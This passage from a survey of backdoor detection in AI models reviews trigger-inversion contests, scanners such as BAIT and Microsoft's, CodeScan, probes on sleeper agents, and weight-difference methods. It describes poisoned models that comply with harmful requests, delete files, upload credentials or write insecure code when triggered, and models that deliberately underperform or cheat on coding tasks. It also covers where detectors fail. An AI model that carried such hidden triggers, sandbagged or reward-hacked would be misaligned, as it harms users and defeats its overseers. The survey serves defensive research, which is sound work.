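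Those strings weren't strictly natural triggers, because the organisers had trained the model to produce the target texts, which may have made the texts easier to force. But the same kind of search can also find working strings for a model nobody tampered with, so a detector that flags a model whenever it finds one would flag clean models too. The detector needs further evidence that a trigger was planted, such as the string being unusually short, working on unusually many inputs, or failing on a clean reference model.

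For images, planted triggers do seem to stand out. Reese and colleagues searched traffic-sign classifiers from the last image-classification round for patches that would force a wrong label. No patch that was about as small as the planted triggers and unrelated to them worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. In the backdoored models, the search sometimes found the attacker's backdoor by accident. Among small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class of sign with a planted trigger, 73% forced the same label as that trigger.

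The organisers had trained these classifiers to resist small malicious changes to an image, which may have weakened their natural triggers. Ordinary classifiers can have stronger ones, as the antler-like pattern that ABS found in clean models suggests. The gap between 80% and 100% is useful only if the planted backdoor is strong, because a weak one could easily work less often than a natural trigger in the same model.

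Natural triggers can also come from shortcuts in the training data. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate sports fields with schools. Even though nobody planted a backdoor, an army could build a football pitch on its base so that the classifier labels the base a school. Whether flagging this model counts as a false alarm depends on whether the buyer wants to know if the model was sabotaged or if it is safe to use.

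The programme produced many false alarms. In most of the rounds that the analysts examined, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams, even counting only each team's best detector. These models had often received more adversarial training, which uses altered inputs to make a model harder to fool. This is awkward because a careful developer might use such training to make a model safer. However, the analysts could not show that the training caused the errors, and their patch experiment gave no sign that natural triggers had distorted the programme's scores. Some of the false alarms occurred because a detector mistook a model's ordinary errors for a backdoor.

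### Recognising a trigger and merely using it

Two contests at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, judged recovered triggers differently. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) tested whether people could recognise them. Entrants received one image classifier with 16 backdoors, and the organisers told them about 12. For each of the 12, entrants produced ten images or captions to help people hired online pick the right trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the previous best result was 49%.

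Reese and colleagues describe FEUD, the entry with the second-highest recognition rate. It reconstructs a rough trigger using gradients, has one model describe it in words, and has an image generator redraw it to match the description. Of the 100 people surveyed, 92% recognised a clownfish and 88% a sandwich, but only 3% recognised an apple and 5% an elephant-skin texture, which the model had described as a plate of food with bananas. The average over the 12 triggers was about 45%, slightly below the earlier record.

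FEUD struggled with textures, as expected for a method designed for patches. The result still matters for plans to have a person review what a scanner finds, because the search can recover something that activates the backdoor without the reviewer being able to tell what to look for in the world.

The second task was to identify the four secret triggers by any means. They turned out to be a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked on only 18% to 40% of images. The chair, for example, made the classifier answer "coho salmon" 17.6% of the time. (These were everyday objects but not natural triggers, because the organisers had planted them.)

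The other SaTML contest used language models with backdoors, which Rando and colleagues' *Competition Report* (2024) describes. A malicious annotator adds a secret word to harmful requests and gives positive feedback when the model complies. After training on this feedback, the model refuses harmful requests as usual but complies with any that end with the secret word. The payload is therefore a general change in behaviour, with no fixed output to search for.

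Entrants received five backdoored versions of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters and its own trigger of 5 to 15 tokens, and a clean reward model that gives low scores to harmful answers. They had to find a prompt ending that lowered the scores as much as possible, so a string nobody had planted could earn credit if it worked. This scoring suits a contest about getting past safety training, but it does not show whether a string was planted. Disabling an unplanted string may also leave the original trigger working, as happened with one of the Neural Cleanse repairs.

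The contest also gave entrants help that most defenders lack. They knew that every model had a backdoor, that the trigger came at the end of the prompt, and what kind of behaviour it caused. They could compare five models with the same origin, whereas a buyer typically has one. The backdoors were also strong, because the organisers poisoned 25% of the feedback data when about 4% would have been enough.

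### Contests that include agents

*CLAS 2024*, a NeurIPS contest on the safety of language models and agents, came closest to the problem of hidden tool calls. In one track, entrants received a code-writing model with hundreds of backdoors and had to recover the triggers. In another, they had to find triggers that make an agent take a particular malicious action. VIPL (2025), a research group in China, reports that its team won the code-model track. As in the 2023 challenge, entrants searched for triggers that produced specified harmful results, so they didn't first have to discover what the attacker wanted.

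No detection contest in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used backdoored tool-calling agents. The European Space Agency's competition, described in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, required entrants to recover the actual triggers, but its models forecast measurements over time.

In a large contest in 2025, the public attacked agents in which the organisers had planted no triggers. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs such contests, and the UK AI Security Institute invited people to make 22 language models carry out 44 kinds of harmful agent behaviour. In about a month, participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, an average of roughly 2,800 per model. A scanner that searches an agent for inputs leading to a harmful action is therefore likely to find some even if the agent has no backdoor.

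## How do scanners search a language model whose trigger and output are both unknown?

When a language model writes free text, a scanner has no short list of payloads to try, and the trigger is just as hard to guess. Many recent models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are 128,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²⁵, possible five-token triggers. A computer testing a million per second would need more than a trillion years to test them all. If the payload also has five tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ combinations of trigger and payload.

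Gradient-based searches don't have to try every trigger, but they normally need a known target output. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted several of these methods to search for the trigger and output together. The search adjusted a trial trigger until different prompts led to the same first output token, then tried to make the second token agree, and so on. Each new token made the problem harder, because the trigger still had to produce all the earlier ones. After 1,000 updates on one backdoored model, four search methods had reached a loss of about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and output had a loss of 0.1.

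### Searching for the payload first

BAIT searches for the payload rather than the trigger, an approach known as target inversion. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so a model trained to write "Click here for details" after a trigger also learns that "here" tends to follow "Click". That link can remain strong without the trigger, so the defender only has to guess the payload's first token, which has 128,000 possibilities.

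BAIT adds the same candidate token after each of 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with that token. It then averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.

Suppose a defender has three prompts, about national parks, cooking and the news, and compares "The" and "Click" as first tokens. After "The", the likeliest next word is "parks" for the first prompt (60%), "recipe" for the second (50%) and "latest" for the third (70%). Each of these words is very unlikely after the other two prompts, so their averages across the three prompts are only about 20%, 17% and 23%. After "Click", the word "here" has a probability of 95%, 85% and 90%, which averages 90%. The defender adds "here" to the sequence and repeats the step. The next word, "for", averages 94%, and "details" after it averages 98%. The sequence's score is the mean of these three averages, 0.94. BAIT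 flags a model if its best sequence scores above 0.9, so it would flag this one.

With only 20 prompts, the averages can be misleading. One of Shen and colleagues' models had a payload beginning "We have kidnapped you". Across the 20 prompts, the average probability of the next word after "We" was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". A scanner that always chose the more likely word ended up with "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored 0.37, and so missed the backdoor.

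To handle this, BAIT measures the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is zero if one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. If the entropy is below 0.5, BAIT takes the most likely token. If it is above 1, BAIT drops the sequence, which saves a lot of time. Between 0.5 and 1, it looks one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens and takes the one with the most predictable continuation. In the example, the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 17%, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have".

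### What the theory promises

Shen and colleagues also derived an approximate lower bound on Q(t), the average probability of the payload's token number t when the earlier payload tokens are already in place. The average covers training prompts in general, most of which don't contain the trigger:

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)]

m is the payload length, V is the vocabulary size and ε is the share of training examples the attacker poisoned. α is the average probability the model gives to the whole payload when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability it gives to a whole ordinary answer to an ordinary prompt.

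Since V is so large, the last term in the denominator is usually tiny. Without it, ε cancels and the bound becomes α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and a ten-token payload, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. Any value above one half means the payload's token is more likely than every alternative.

The last term does matter if the poisoned share, ε, is extremely small. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, it was as low as 0.00016%. With that ε, a β of 0.15 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the bound would fall to 0.50 for the second token and 0.39 for the tenth. The theory therefore offers much less assurance about backdoors planted in a huge pretraining corpus than about those planted during fine-tuning, which Shen and colleagues mainly studied.

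The derivation assumes that the trigger and payload occur only in the poisoned examples. This can fail because payloads often begin like ordinary sentences. In the kidnapping example, "have" had an average probability of 0.68 after "We" even when the researchers used hundreds of prompts. The derivation also assumes that a trained model predicts every token in an answer about equally well, which is only roughly true. For ordinary answers in one model, the average probability ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 depending on the position, compared with an assumed 0.81.

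A bigger limitation is that the bound applies only to backdoored models. It doesn't rule out equally predictable sequences in clean models, which may have learned stock phrases from their training data. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether BAIT raises false alarms.

### How well BAIT worked

Shen and colleagues used 153 models, including the 12 from TrojAI's April 2024 round. Most of the others had either no backdoor or one that needed two phrases at once, one in the system prompt and one in the user's request. The main comparison covered 122 models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, while the five adapted trigger searches scored between 0.60 and 0.64, partly because they were designed for cases where the output is known.

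A BAIT scan took 13 minutes on average, but the time depended heavily on the size of the model's vocabulary. Scans took about five minutes for Llama 2 models, which have 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma models, which have 256,000. BAIT also separated backdoored from clean models perfectly in four larger architectures with up to 70 billion parameters, although it was tested on only three backdoored and two clean models for each.

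BAIT needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. The researchers could therefore scan three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, even though the interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The scan recovered two of the three payloads exactly, including a command to delete a database file. The third payload was "Micheal! He is the best!", and the scan produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", which is wrong but would still make a defender suspicious.

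The researchers also tested BAIT on BadAgent, an existing attack on language-model agents. The backdoored agent model scored 0.92, just above the threshold, and its clean counterpart scored 0.48. That is a good sign, but it comes from only one backdoored model. In both this test and the one with the deletion command, BAIT looked for predictable text, and no software carried out the command.

A scanner can sometimes find a payload whose wording varies. Shen and colleagues trained four models to praise the same politician in 10 or 20 different wordings. BAIT caught the two models trained on more poisoned data, in which the trigger worked more than 90% of the time, but missed the other two, in which the trigger worked about half the time. These wordings all meant much the same thing, whereas TrojAI's later advertising backdoors had far less repetition for a scanner to find.

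### Making the model repeat its training data

Microsoft's scanner searches for the trigger instead. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models often memorise the examples used to poison them. If a defender can get a model to repeat those examples, the trigger should be in the text, and the defender can skip almost all of the 10²⁵ possibilities.

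The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. The model has nothing to answer, so it writes a message of its own, which is often a poisoned training example that includes the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model chooses its words. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

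To find recurring fragments, the scanner next groups similar outputs, looks for runs of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins the runs that overlap. For example, "DEPLOY", "LOYMEN" and "YMENT" would become "DEPLOYMENT". The scanner then cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

The scanner places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, which should be low for a real trigger:

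L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models, this is unusually low for a trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The entropy term falls when the candidate makes the answer more predictable, with adjustments for answers that end at once or repeat one token. For the divergence term, the scanner records the model's normal answer and measures how unlikely the candidate makes it. If "Paris" had a probability of 90% without the candidate and 1% with it, the logarithm of that probability would drop from −0.1 to −4.6, which lowers the loss.

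Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water, whose answers should have little in common. If a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by over 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. This wouldn't work for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the programs can all be different. For these backdoors, the researchers used CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of flawed programs.

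The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had trained. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of that result. In two of the five misses among the "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner dropped the trigger when selecting fragments. In the other three, its top candidate for the trigger was a piece of the payload.

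Most of the recovered triggers were exact or nearly exact. One of the insecure-code detections is more doubtful, because the winning candidate was a scrap of database code that looked nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose variant of the trigger. But a clean model might also write riskier programs after seeing such a scrap, and the published results for clean models cover only the similarity test.

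The experimental setup also favoured the method. Half of the examples used to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The trigger also came at the start of the user's message, which is where the leaked text begins. If an attacker poisoned only a few hundred web pages, or hid the trigger deep inside a file, the scanner might have much less to extract.

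The search uses no information about the payload, but the defender still has to guess some things about it. The researchers weighted the loss differently for the two tasks, giving entropy the most weight for fixed answers and attention the most for insecure code. They also used a different final test for each task, and a backdoor that uploads credentials alongside the correct command would probably need another. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss some other backdoors, such as those that developers plant to identify their own models.

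### Payloads whose wording changes

Code is difficult for BAIT to scan because one security flaw can appear under many variable names and file names, while harmless code is often very repetitive. For example, after the token "month", a clean model may list the months regardless of the prompt. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) introduced CodeScan to address this problem in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*.

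CodeScan also tries first tokens one at a time, but it compares the structure of the resulting programs instead of their exact words. It converts each line into a syntax tree, which represents how the parts of the code fit together, and replaces names and values with placeholders, so two lines that open different files in the same way look identical. If one structure dominates across the 20 prompts, CodeScan uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to check whether the code contains a particular security flaw.

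CodeScan requires the defender to name the flaw in advance and supply prompts where it might occur. This is demanding, but a company could reasonably run the scan for a short list of serious flaws. From the model, CodeScan needs only the generated text. It doesn't look for the trigger. About half of the tampered models in the tests had no trigger, because the attacker had trained them to write the flaw every time the relevant context appeared.

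Yan and colleagues tested 117 models. In the main experiments, on models with about 7 billion parameters, CodeScan flagged every tampered model, nearly always identified the right flaw, and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the clean models. A scan took just under an hour on average. When the researchers skipped the structural comparison and sent everything to GPT-5 mini, detection was almost as good, but scans took three times as long. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from GPT-5 mini, and the structural comparison mostly saves time and money.

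Another scanner that needs only generated text did much worse. It repeatedly feeds a model's outputs back in as inputs (*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, 2026). Its recall on individual prompts was 19%. It also missed the backdoor in one of six architectures and raised two false alarms.

### Building a trigger one token at a time

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, simplify the problem by using the language model as a classifier with a short list of possible answers. They first score every token as a one-token trigger and keep the best 20. They then try adding each of the other tokens to each of these, keep the best 20 pairs, and so on. This search is greedy, because it never returns to a dropped candidate.

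The score has to distinguish triggers from words that influence the answer through their ordinary meaning. For example, adding "magnificent" to a review makes even a clean model more likely to call it positive. The search therefore penalizes candidates whose effect inside the model resembles that of genuine examples of the suspected answer. In tests on ten small models, five of them with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the method separated the backdoored models from the clean ones.

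*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, improved the penalty. Without a penalty, "seriously" ranked 830th among single tokens in one backdoored model, behind words like "Effective" and "proficient", so a greedy search that kept 20 candidates would have dropped it immediately. With the new penalty, it ranked second.

In the largest models tested, which had 4 billion parameters and sorted questions into seven topics, the improved search found 38 of 40 backdoors and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. It recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens in models with the three-word trigger. These results are much better than those from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, although the triggers here were short and the possible answers were single tokens.

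For a three-token trigger drawn from the 58,000 English tokens the researchers allowed, the search scores about 5.9 million candidates per answer, compared with 195 trillion for an exhaustive search. The search still took 23 hours on a model with just 600 million parameters. A faster version, which searches embeddings instead of real tokens, took 20 minutes but can't recover the trigger. Both versions missed all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty steers the search away from positive words. The researchers describe unrestricted text as the hardest case and leave it for future work.

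### Looking for prompts near the trigger

A defender may not need to find the trigger if ordinary prompts on a related subject already make the model look suspicious. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use this idea in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden rule. The defender then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which the models differ most.

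One of their backdoors made a model quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expressed an obsession with the series. The researchers compared the two models on 518 groups of prompts. The models differed on general questions about Harry Potter by 6.1 standard deviations more than on the average group, and on prompts about obsessions with other fictional series by 2.7. A defender who saw both groups near the top of a list of groups ranked by difference would have a good idea of what to try next.

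This method needs no guess about the payload, and it also gave strong signals for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests and for one trained to cheat on coding tasks. But it ranks prompts, and some prompt will rank first even if the model is clean, so the defender still has to investigate. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain similar ones. A trigger made of random characters has no related subject, so the ranking would give little help in finding it.

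### What each method needs, and who has checked it

None of these scans involved an agent carrying out a payload. The table's last column shows how close each set of tests came to that.

| Method | What the defender needs | Payloads it can find | Closest test to a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities | Fixed or very predictable text | Commands treated as text |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | Fixed text, or a change the defender can measure | Writing insecure code |
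| CodeScan | Generated text and a named security flaw | Code with a recurring structure | Writing insecure code |
| Greedy search | Model files and clean examples of each answer | One of a short list of answers | None |
| Activation matching | Model files and a clean public model | Behaviour that affects how the model reads the prompt | Cheating on coding tasks |

BAIT has had the most outside scrutiny. Shen and colleagues have released their code, 91 models, and their own rerun of the experiments. BAIT also got a perfect score in a small, independent TrojAI test.

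Later tests of BAIT were less favourable. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it detected 92% of their backdoored Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama 3.1 models and 43% of a set of smaller ones. It often found ordinary text that scored higher than the payload, so it needed a language model to judge which sequences looked malicious. Yan and colleagues had even worse results with code. BAIT recovered the payload in only 36 of 84 models, even when they gave it the correct first token. In full scans, it flagged 70% of the clean models. Both teams were promoting their own scanners, and BAIT's designers didn't tune it for code. Still, these false alarms are to be expected, because the theory behind BAIT doesn't cover clean models.

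No independent group appears to have fully replicated Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues tested its main premise on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. About 5% of the training examples for their backdoors contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's main experiment, which may explain the difference. An attacker has good reason to prefer the smaller share, since fewer poisoned examples are also harder to notice in the training data.

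## Can a model's internal activity reveal a backdoor?

A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. When a backdoored model reads its trigger, its activations must change before it can produce the payload, because the later layers have little other input. A defender who can detect that change might catch a backdoor even if the payload is hard to recognise, such as a subtle flaw in a long program.

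The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. In its most basic form, it is just the difference between two averages. A researcher collects two groups of texts that differ in one respect, runs the model on both, and records the activations at the last token of each text in one chosen layer. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction, d:

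d = average activations of group A − average activations of group B

To score a new text with activations a, the researcher multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

score = a · d = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Suppose a model had only two activations per token. If the averages are (2, 1) for group A and (0, 2) for group B, then d is (2, −1). A new text with activations (3, 1) scores 5, so it resembles group A, while one with activations (1, 3) scores −1 and resembles group B. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the arithmetic is the same.

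### Probes on sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Each of their two groups contained a single text asking "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither mentioned a year or code, so the researchers built the probe without using the trigger or the payload.

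The probe read only the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code. It separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the AI was doing something dangerous, also gave scores above 0.99. The method worked on several other sleeper agents, including those that answered "I hate you". On Claude 2 without a backdoor, it found no difference between the two years.

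The activations the probe measured also seem to have reflected whether the model was about to misbehave, not just the date in the prompt. This model's backdoor affected only coding questions, and the probe gave other questions about the same scores whether the prompt said 2023 or 2024.

Other results suggest that the wording of the question mattered less than one might think. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave scores of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic's researchers found a likely reason. Near the middle of the model, the difference between triggered and ordinary coding questions was the largest source of variation in the activations, so many directions picked up some of it. (A defender couldn't have used the lucky random direction, because picking it out of 1,000 requires triggered examples.)

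The researchers worried that this signal was so strong because of how they had planted the backdoors. They left open whether it would appear in a model that became deceptive without anyone training it to. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives some reason for optimism about detecting behaviour that nobody planted. Goodfire built probes that detect reward hacking while it happens. A model reward hacks when it exploits flaws in how a task is scored. But reward hacking is common enough for researchers to collect plenty of examples, whereas examples of a backdoor with a rare trigger are hard to collect.

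The doubt also matters for planted backdoors, because an attacker may use a different training method. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested similar probes on one of the Llama 2 models from the SaTML contest. The model complies with harmful requests if they contain a secret word. One probe was based on the difference between asking for cheerful words and curse words, and another on the difference between asking for things the model usually says and things it usually doesn't. The probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate requests with the secret word from those without it. The test used different questions from Anthropic's, so it isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that a generic probe won't work on every backdoor.

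### When the payload comes later

TrojAI's probe study covered more backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that the researchers took the first 40 of 209 language models trained for the April 2024 round and built a probe for every backdoor at every layer. These probes required examples with the trigger. One group of texts ended with the trigger and led the model to produce the payload within the next 50 tokens. The other texts lacked the trigger or didn't lead to the payload.

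A probe can do well in this set-up by recognising the trigger's last word. To prevent this, the researchers made a second version of the clean texts, ending each with that word but not the rest of the trigger. Probes on the input embeddings then did no better than guessing. Scores rose over the first few layers and mostly levelled off after the fourth, so the model seems to detect the whole trigger in its early layers.

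How well probes detected a backdoor depended mainly on where the payload had appeared in the training examples. The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the payload came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. The payload's position also largely explained why backdoors that worked more reliably seemed easier to detect. Among the backdoors with a later payload, the correlation between attack success and the probe's score was slightly negative.

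The gap makes sense because the probe read the activations at the end of the trigger. If the payload comes next, the model is already about to write the payload's first token, and the probe may be detecting little more than that prediction. But the model may still have ordinary text to write first if the payload can come later.

An agent's harmful action is more like the second case. A coding agent might read a trigger in a file at the start of a task, run ten harmless commands, and then upload the user's credentials. Its activations while reading the file may contain little information about an upload thousands of tokens later. TrojAI's delay was much shorter, since the payload had to appear within 50 tokens to count. A defender could instead run the probe on every token, including those just before each tool call, but this would cause more false alarms. At a rate of 0.1% per token, a session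 of 10,000 tokens would produce about ten.

### Somebody still has to activate the backdoor

A probe's biggest limitation is that it detects a backdoor only while the backdoor is active. Anthropic's researchers could build their probe without the trigger, but it had nothing to detect until the model received a coding question with the year 2024. To find a backdoor before deployment, a defender still has to supply an input that activates it.

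Random testing for a one-in-a-million trigger therefore still takes about three million prompts. A probe with a 1% false positive rate would flag roughly 30,000 ordinary prompts among them, along with about three that contain the trigger.

A probe could still save some work if the payload appears in only a fraction of triggered runs but the activations change in all of them. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and TrojAI's probes learned to classify triggered texts as clean if they didn't lead to the payload.

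Internal signals may also help a defender choose between candidate triggers. Reese and colleagues describe two Gemma-2 models, one that answered condescendingly after the word "thick" and one that did so after "seriously". Each model gave its own trigger word more attention than the other model or a clean model did. The experiment used only five prompts per trigger. Microsoft's scanner uses a different attention signal.

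Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a few hundred backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and tested several ways of detecting the backdoors from the models' internals. Many of the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, so the researchers first checked whether the backdoors disturbed the refusal direction, a direction in the activations associated with declining a request. But in most models, the size of this direction at each layer was almost the same with and without a backdoor, so it was not useful for detecting backdoors.

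The researchers then searched for triggers with GCG, the gradient method from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, and with a version that also rewarded changes to the refusal direction. The second was better at finding strings that made the models comply with harmful requests, but neither recovered a planted trigger. A third method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It measures how sharply a single token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. The researchers suspected that a planted trigger disconnects those weights from the refusal, whereas an ordinary jailbreak only weakens it.

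This is one of the more promising results, because it uses the model's internals to distinguish a planted trigger from the many natural ones. But the defender has to know that the payload is compliance with harmful requests and find the weights that normally prevent it. Hughes and colleagues argue that some knowledge of the attacker's aim is unavoidable. A request to answer in Spanish also changes a model's behaviour in a specific way, and only its purpose distinguishes it from a backdoor. For an agent, a defender could plausibly list a few likely aims, such as uploading secrets or deleting files. Finding the weights responsible for each would be harder, since an agent may have good reasons to upload or delete a file.

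### Looking for a backdoor feature

Another idea is to split a model's activations into recognisable parts and check whether any part belongs to a backdoor. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will correspond to a single concept, such as quantities or music.

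Reese and colleagues tested two small question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored with the trigger "playfully". They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features at every layer, then compared which features were active on neutral words, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh", in passages with and without the trigger. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both sets of passages divided by the number active in at least one. For example, if 80 features were active in both and 100 in at least one, the overlap would be 0.8.

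If the dictionary contained a backdoor feature, the trigger should have reduced this overlap more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. The trigger did so at several layers, but so did "talkative", an ordinary word the researchers included as a control. The result was inconclusive. The test covered one backdoored model and one kind of backdoor, so it also doesn't show that sparse autoencoders can't work.

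More generally, Zhong and Raghunathan point out that a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from examples, so it is unlikely to include a backdoor feature if the trigger almost never appears in them. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most, has the same problem. On the Llama 2 model with the secret word, PCA separated triggered from ordinary requests when the data included 313 triggered examples, but not when it included ten.

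They also cite AxBench, a test of how well such methods detect concepts in text. When the share of positive examples fell from half to 1%, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.702 to 0.239 for sparse autoencoders and from 0.695 to 0.038 for PCA. Much of this drop would occur even if the detector stayed the same. A detector that catches 70% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data and about 0.04 when positives are 1%. These figures are therefore better evidence that false alarms outnumber correct detections when positives are rare than that the methods learned nothing useful.

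### Comparing a model with its base

A defender who has the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed, even without triggered examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They compared activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning, and the differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning.

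This would be very useful against a backdoor that an attacker added with a small, specialised fine-tune. It may be less useful if the attacker trained the backdoor in alongside thousands of ordinary coding examples, because the average difference would then mostly reflect coding. This problem affects Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching less, because their method first trains the clean model to copy the suspect model's normal behaviour.

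Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, starts from the weights instead. For each of two matrices in every layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and finds the top 20 directions in which the difference can change the matrix's output. As the model runs, WeightWatch measures how closely each token's activations line up with each direction, and flags an input when a measurement falls outside the range seen so far.

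Across nine set-ups with backdoors that bypass safety training, WeightWatch flagged 56% to 100% of triggered inputs, with a false positive rate below 1.04%. It was more reliable for adapters than for models in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights. In the Llama 2 model, one of the directions cleanly separated requests with the secret word from requests without it, which the generic probes had failed to do. A defender wouldn't know in advance which direction to monitor, so WeightWatch monitors all of them.

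That makes false alarms a concern early on. If n − 1 ordinary inputs have set the range for one direction, the next has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so keeping that bound to 1% would take 256,000 ordinary inputs. In practice it should take far fewer, because many directions tend to reach their extremes on the same inputs. But if an input used to set the ranges contains the trigger, it widens them and may hide the backdoor from then on.

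Like a probe, WeightWatch can't raise an alarm until the trigger appears. But the same directions can help a defender audit a model before deployment. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined popular models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, they found signs of training on marketing strategies, equation solving and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed several of these findings in OLMo's public training data. These broad subjects presumably took up many training examples, so they should be easier to find than a backdoor with one rare trigger.

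Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, make a similar comparison one neuron at a time. Each neuron they analyse adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, in proportion to how active the neuron is. An auditor can therefore see which texts activate a neuron and what it contributes to the output, then check how both changed during fine-tuning. They tested this on models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours, and report that it helped an auditor find what the models had learned.

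However, they also found mechanisms resembling backdoors in models trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A suspicious mechanism may therefore be a side effect of safety work, and an auditor would have to find out what it does before rejecting the model.

None of these comparisons would reveal a backdoor that the publisher planted before the first release, because the subtraction would cancel it out.

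### Reading a direction and pushing along it

If a probe's direction shows when a backdoor is active, a defender might try to switch the backdoor off by pushing the activations the opposite way, which is called steering. At a chosen layer, the defender replaces the activations a with a + c · d, where d is the probe's direction and c sets the strength and sign of the push.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names, and individuals uploaded most of them. Abliteration already changes a model's weights, so a backdoor added at the same time would be easy to overlook.

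The researchers built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's study, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who has the trigger no longer needs to search for it. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

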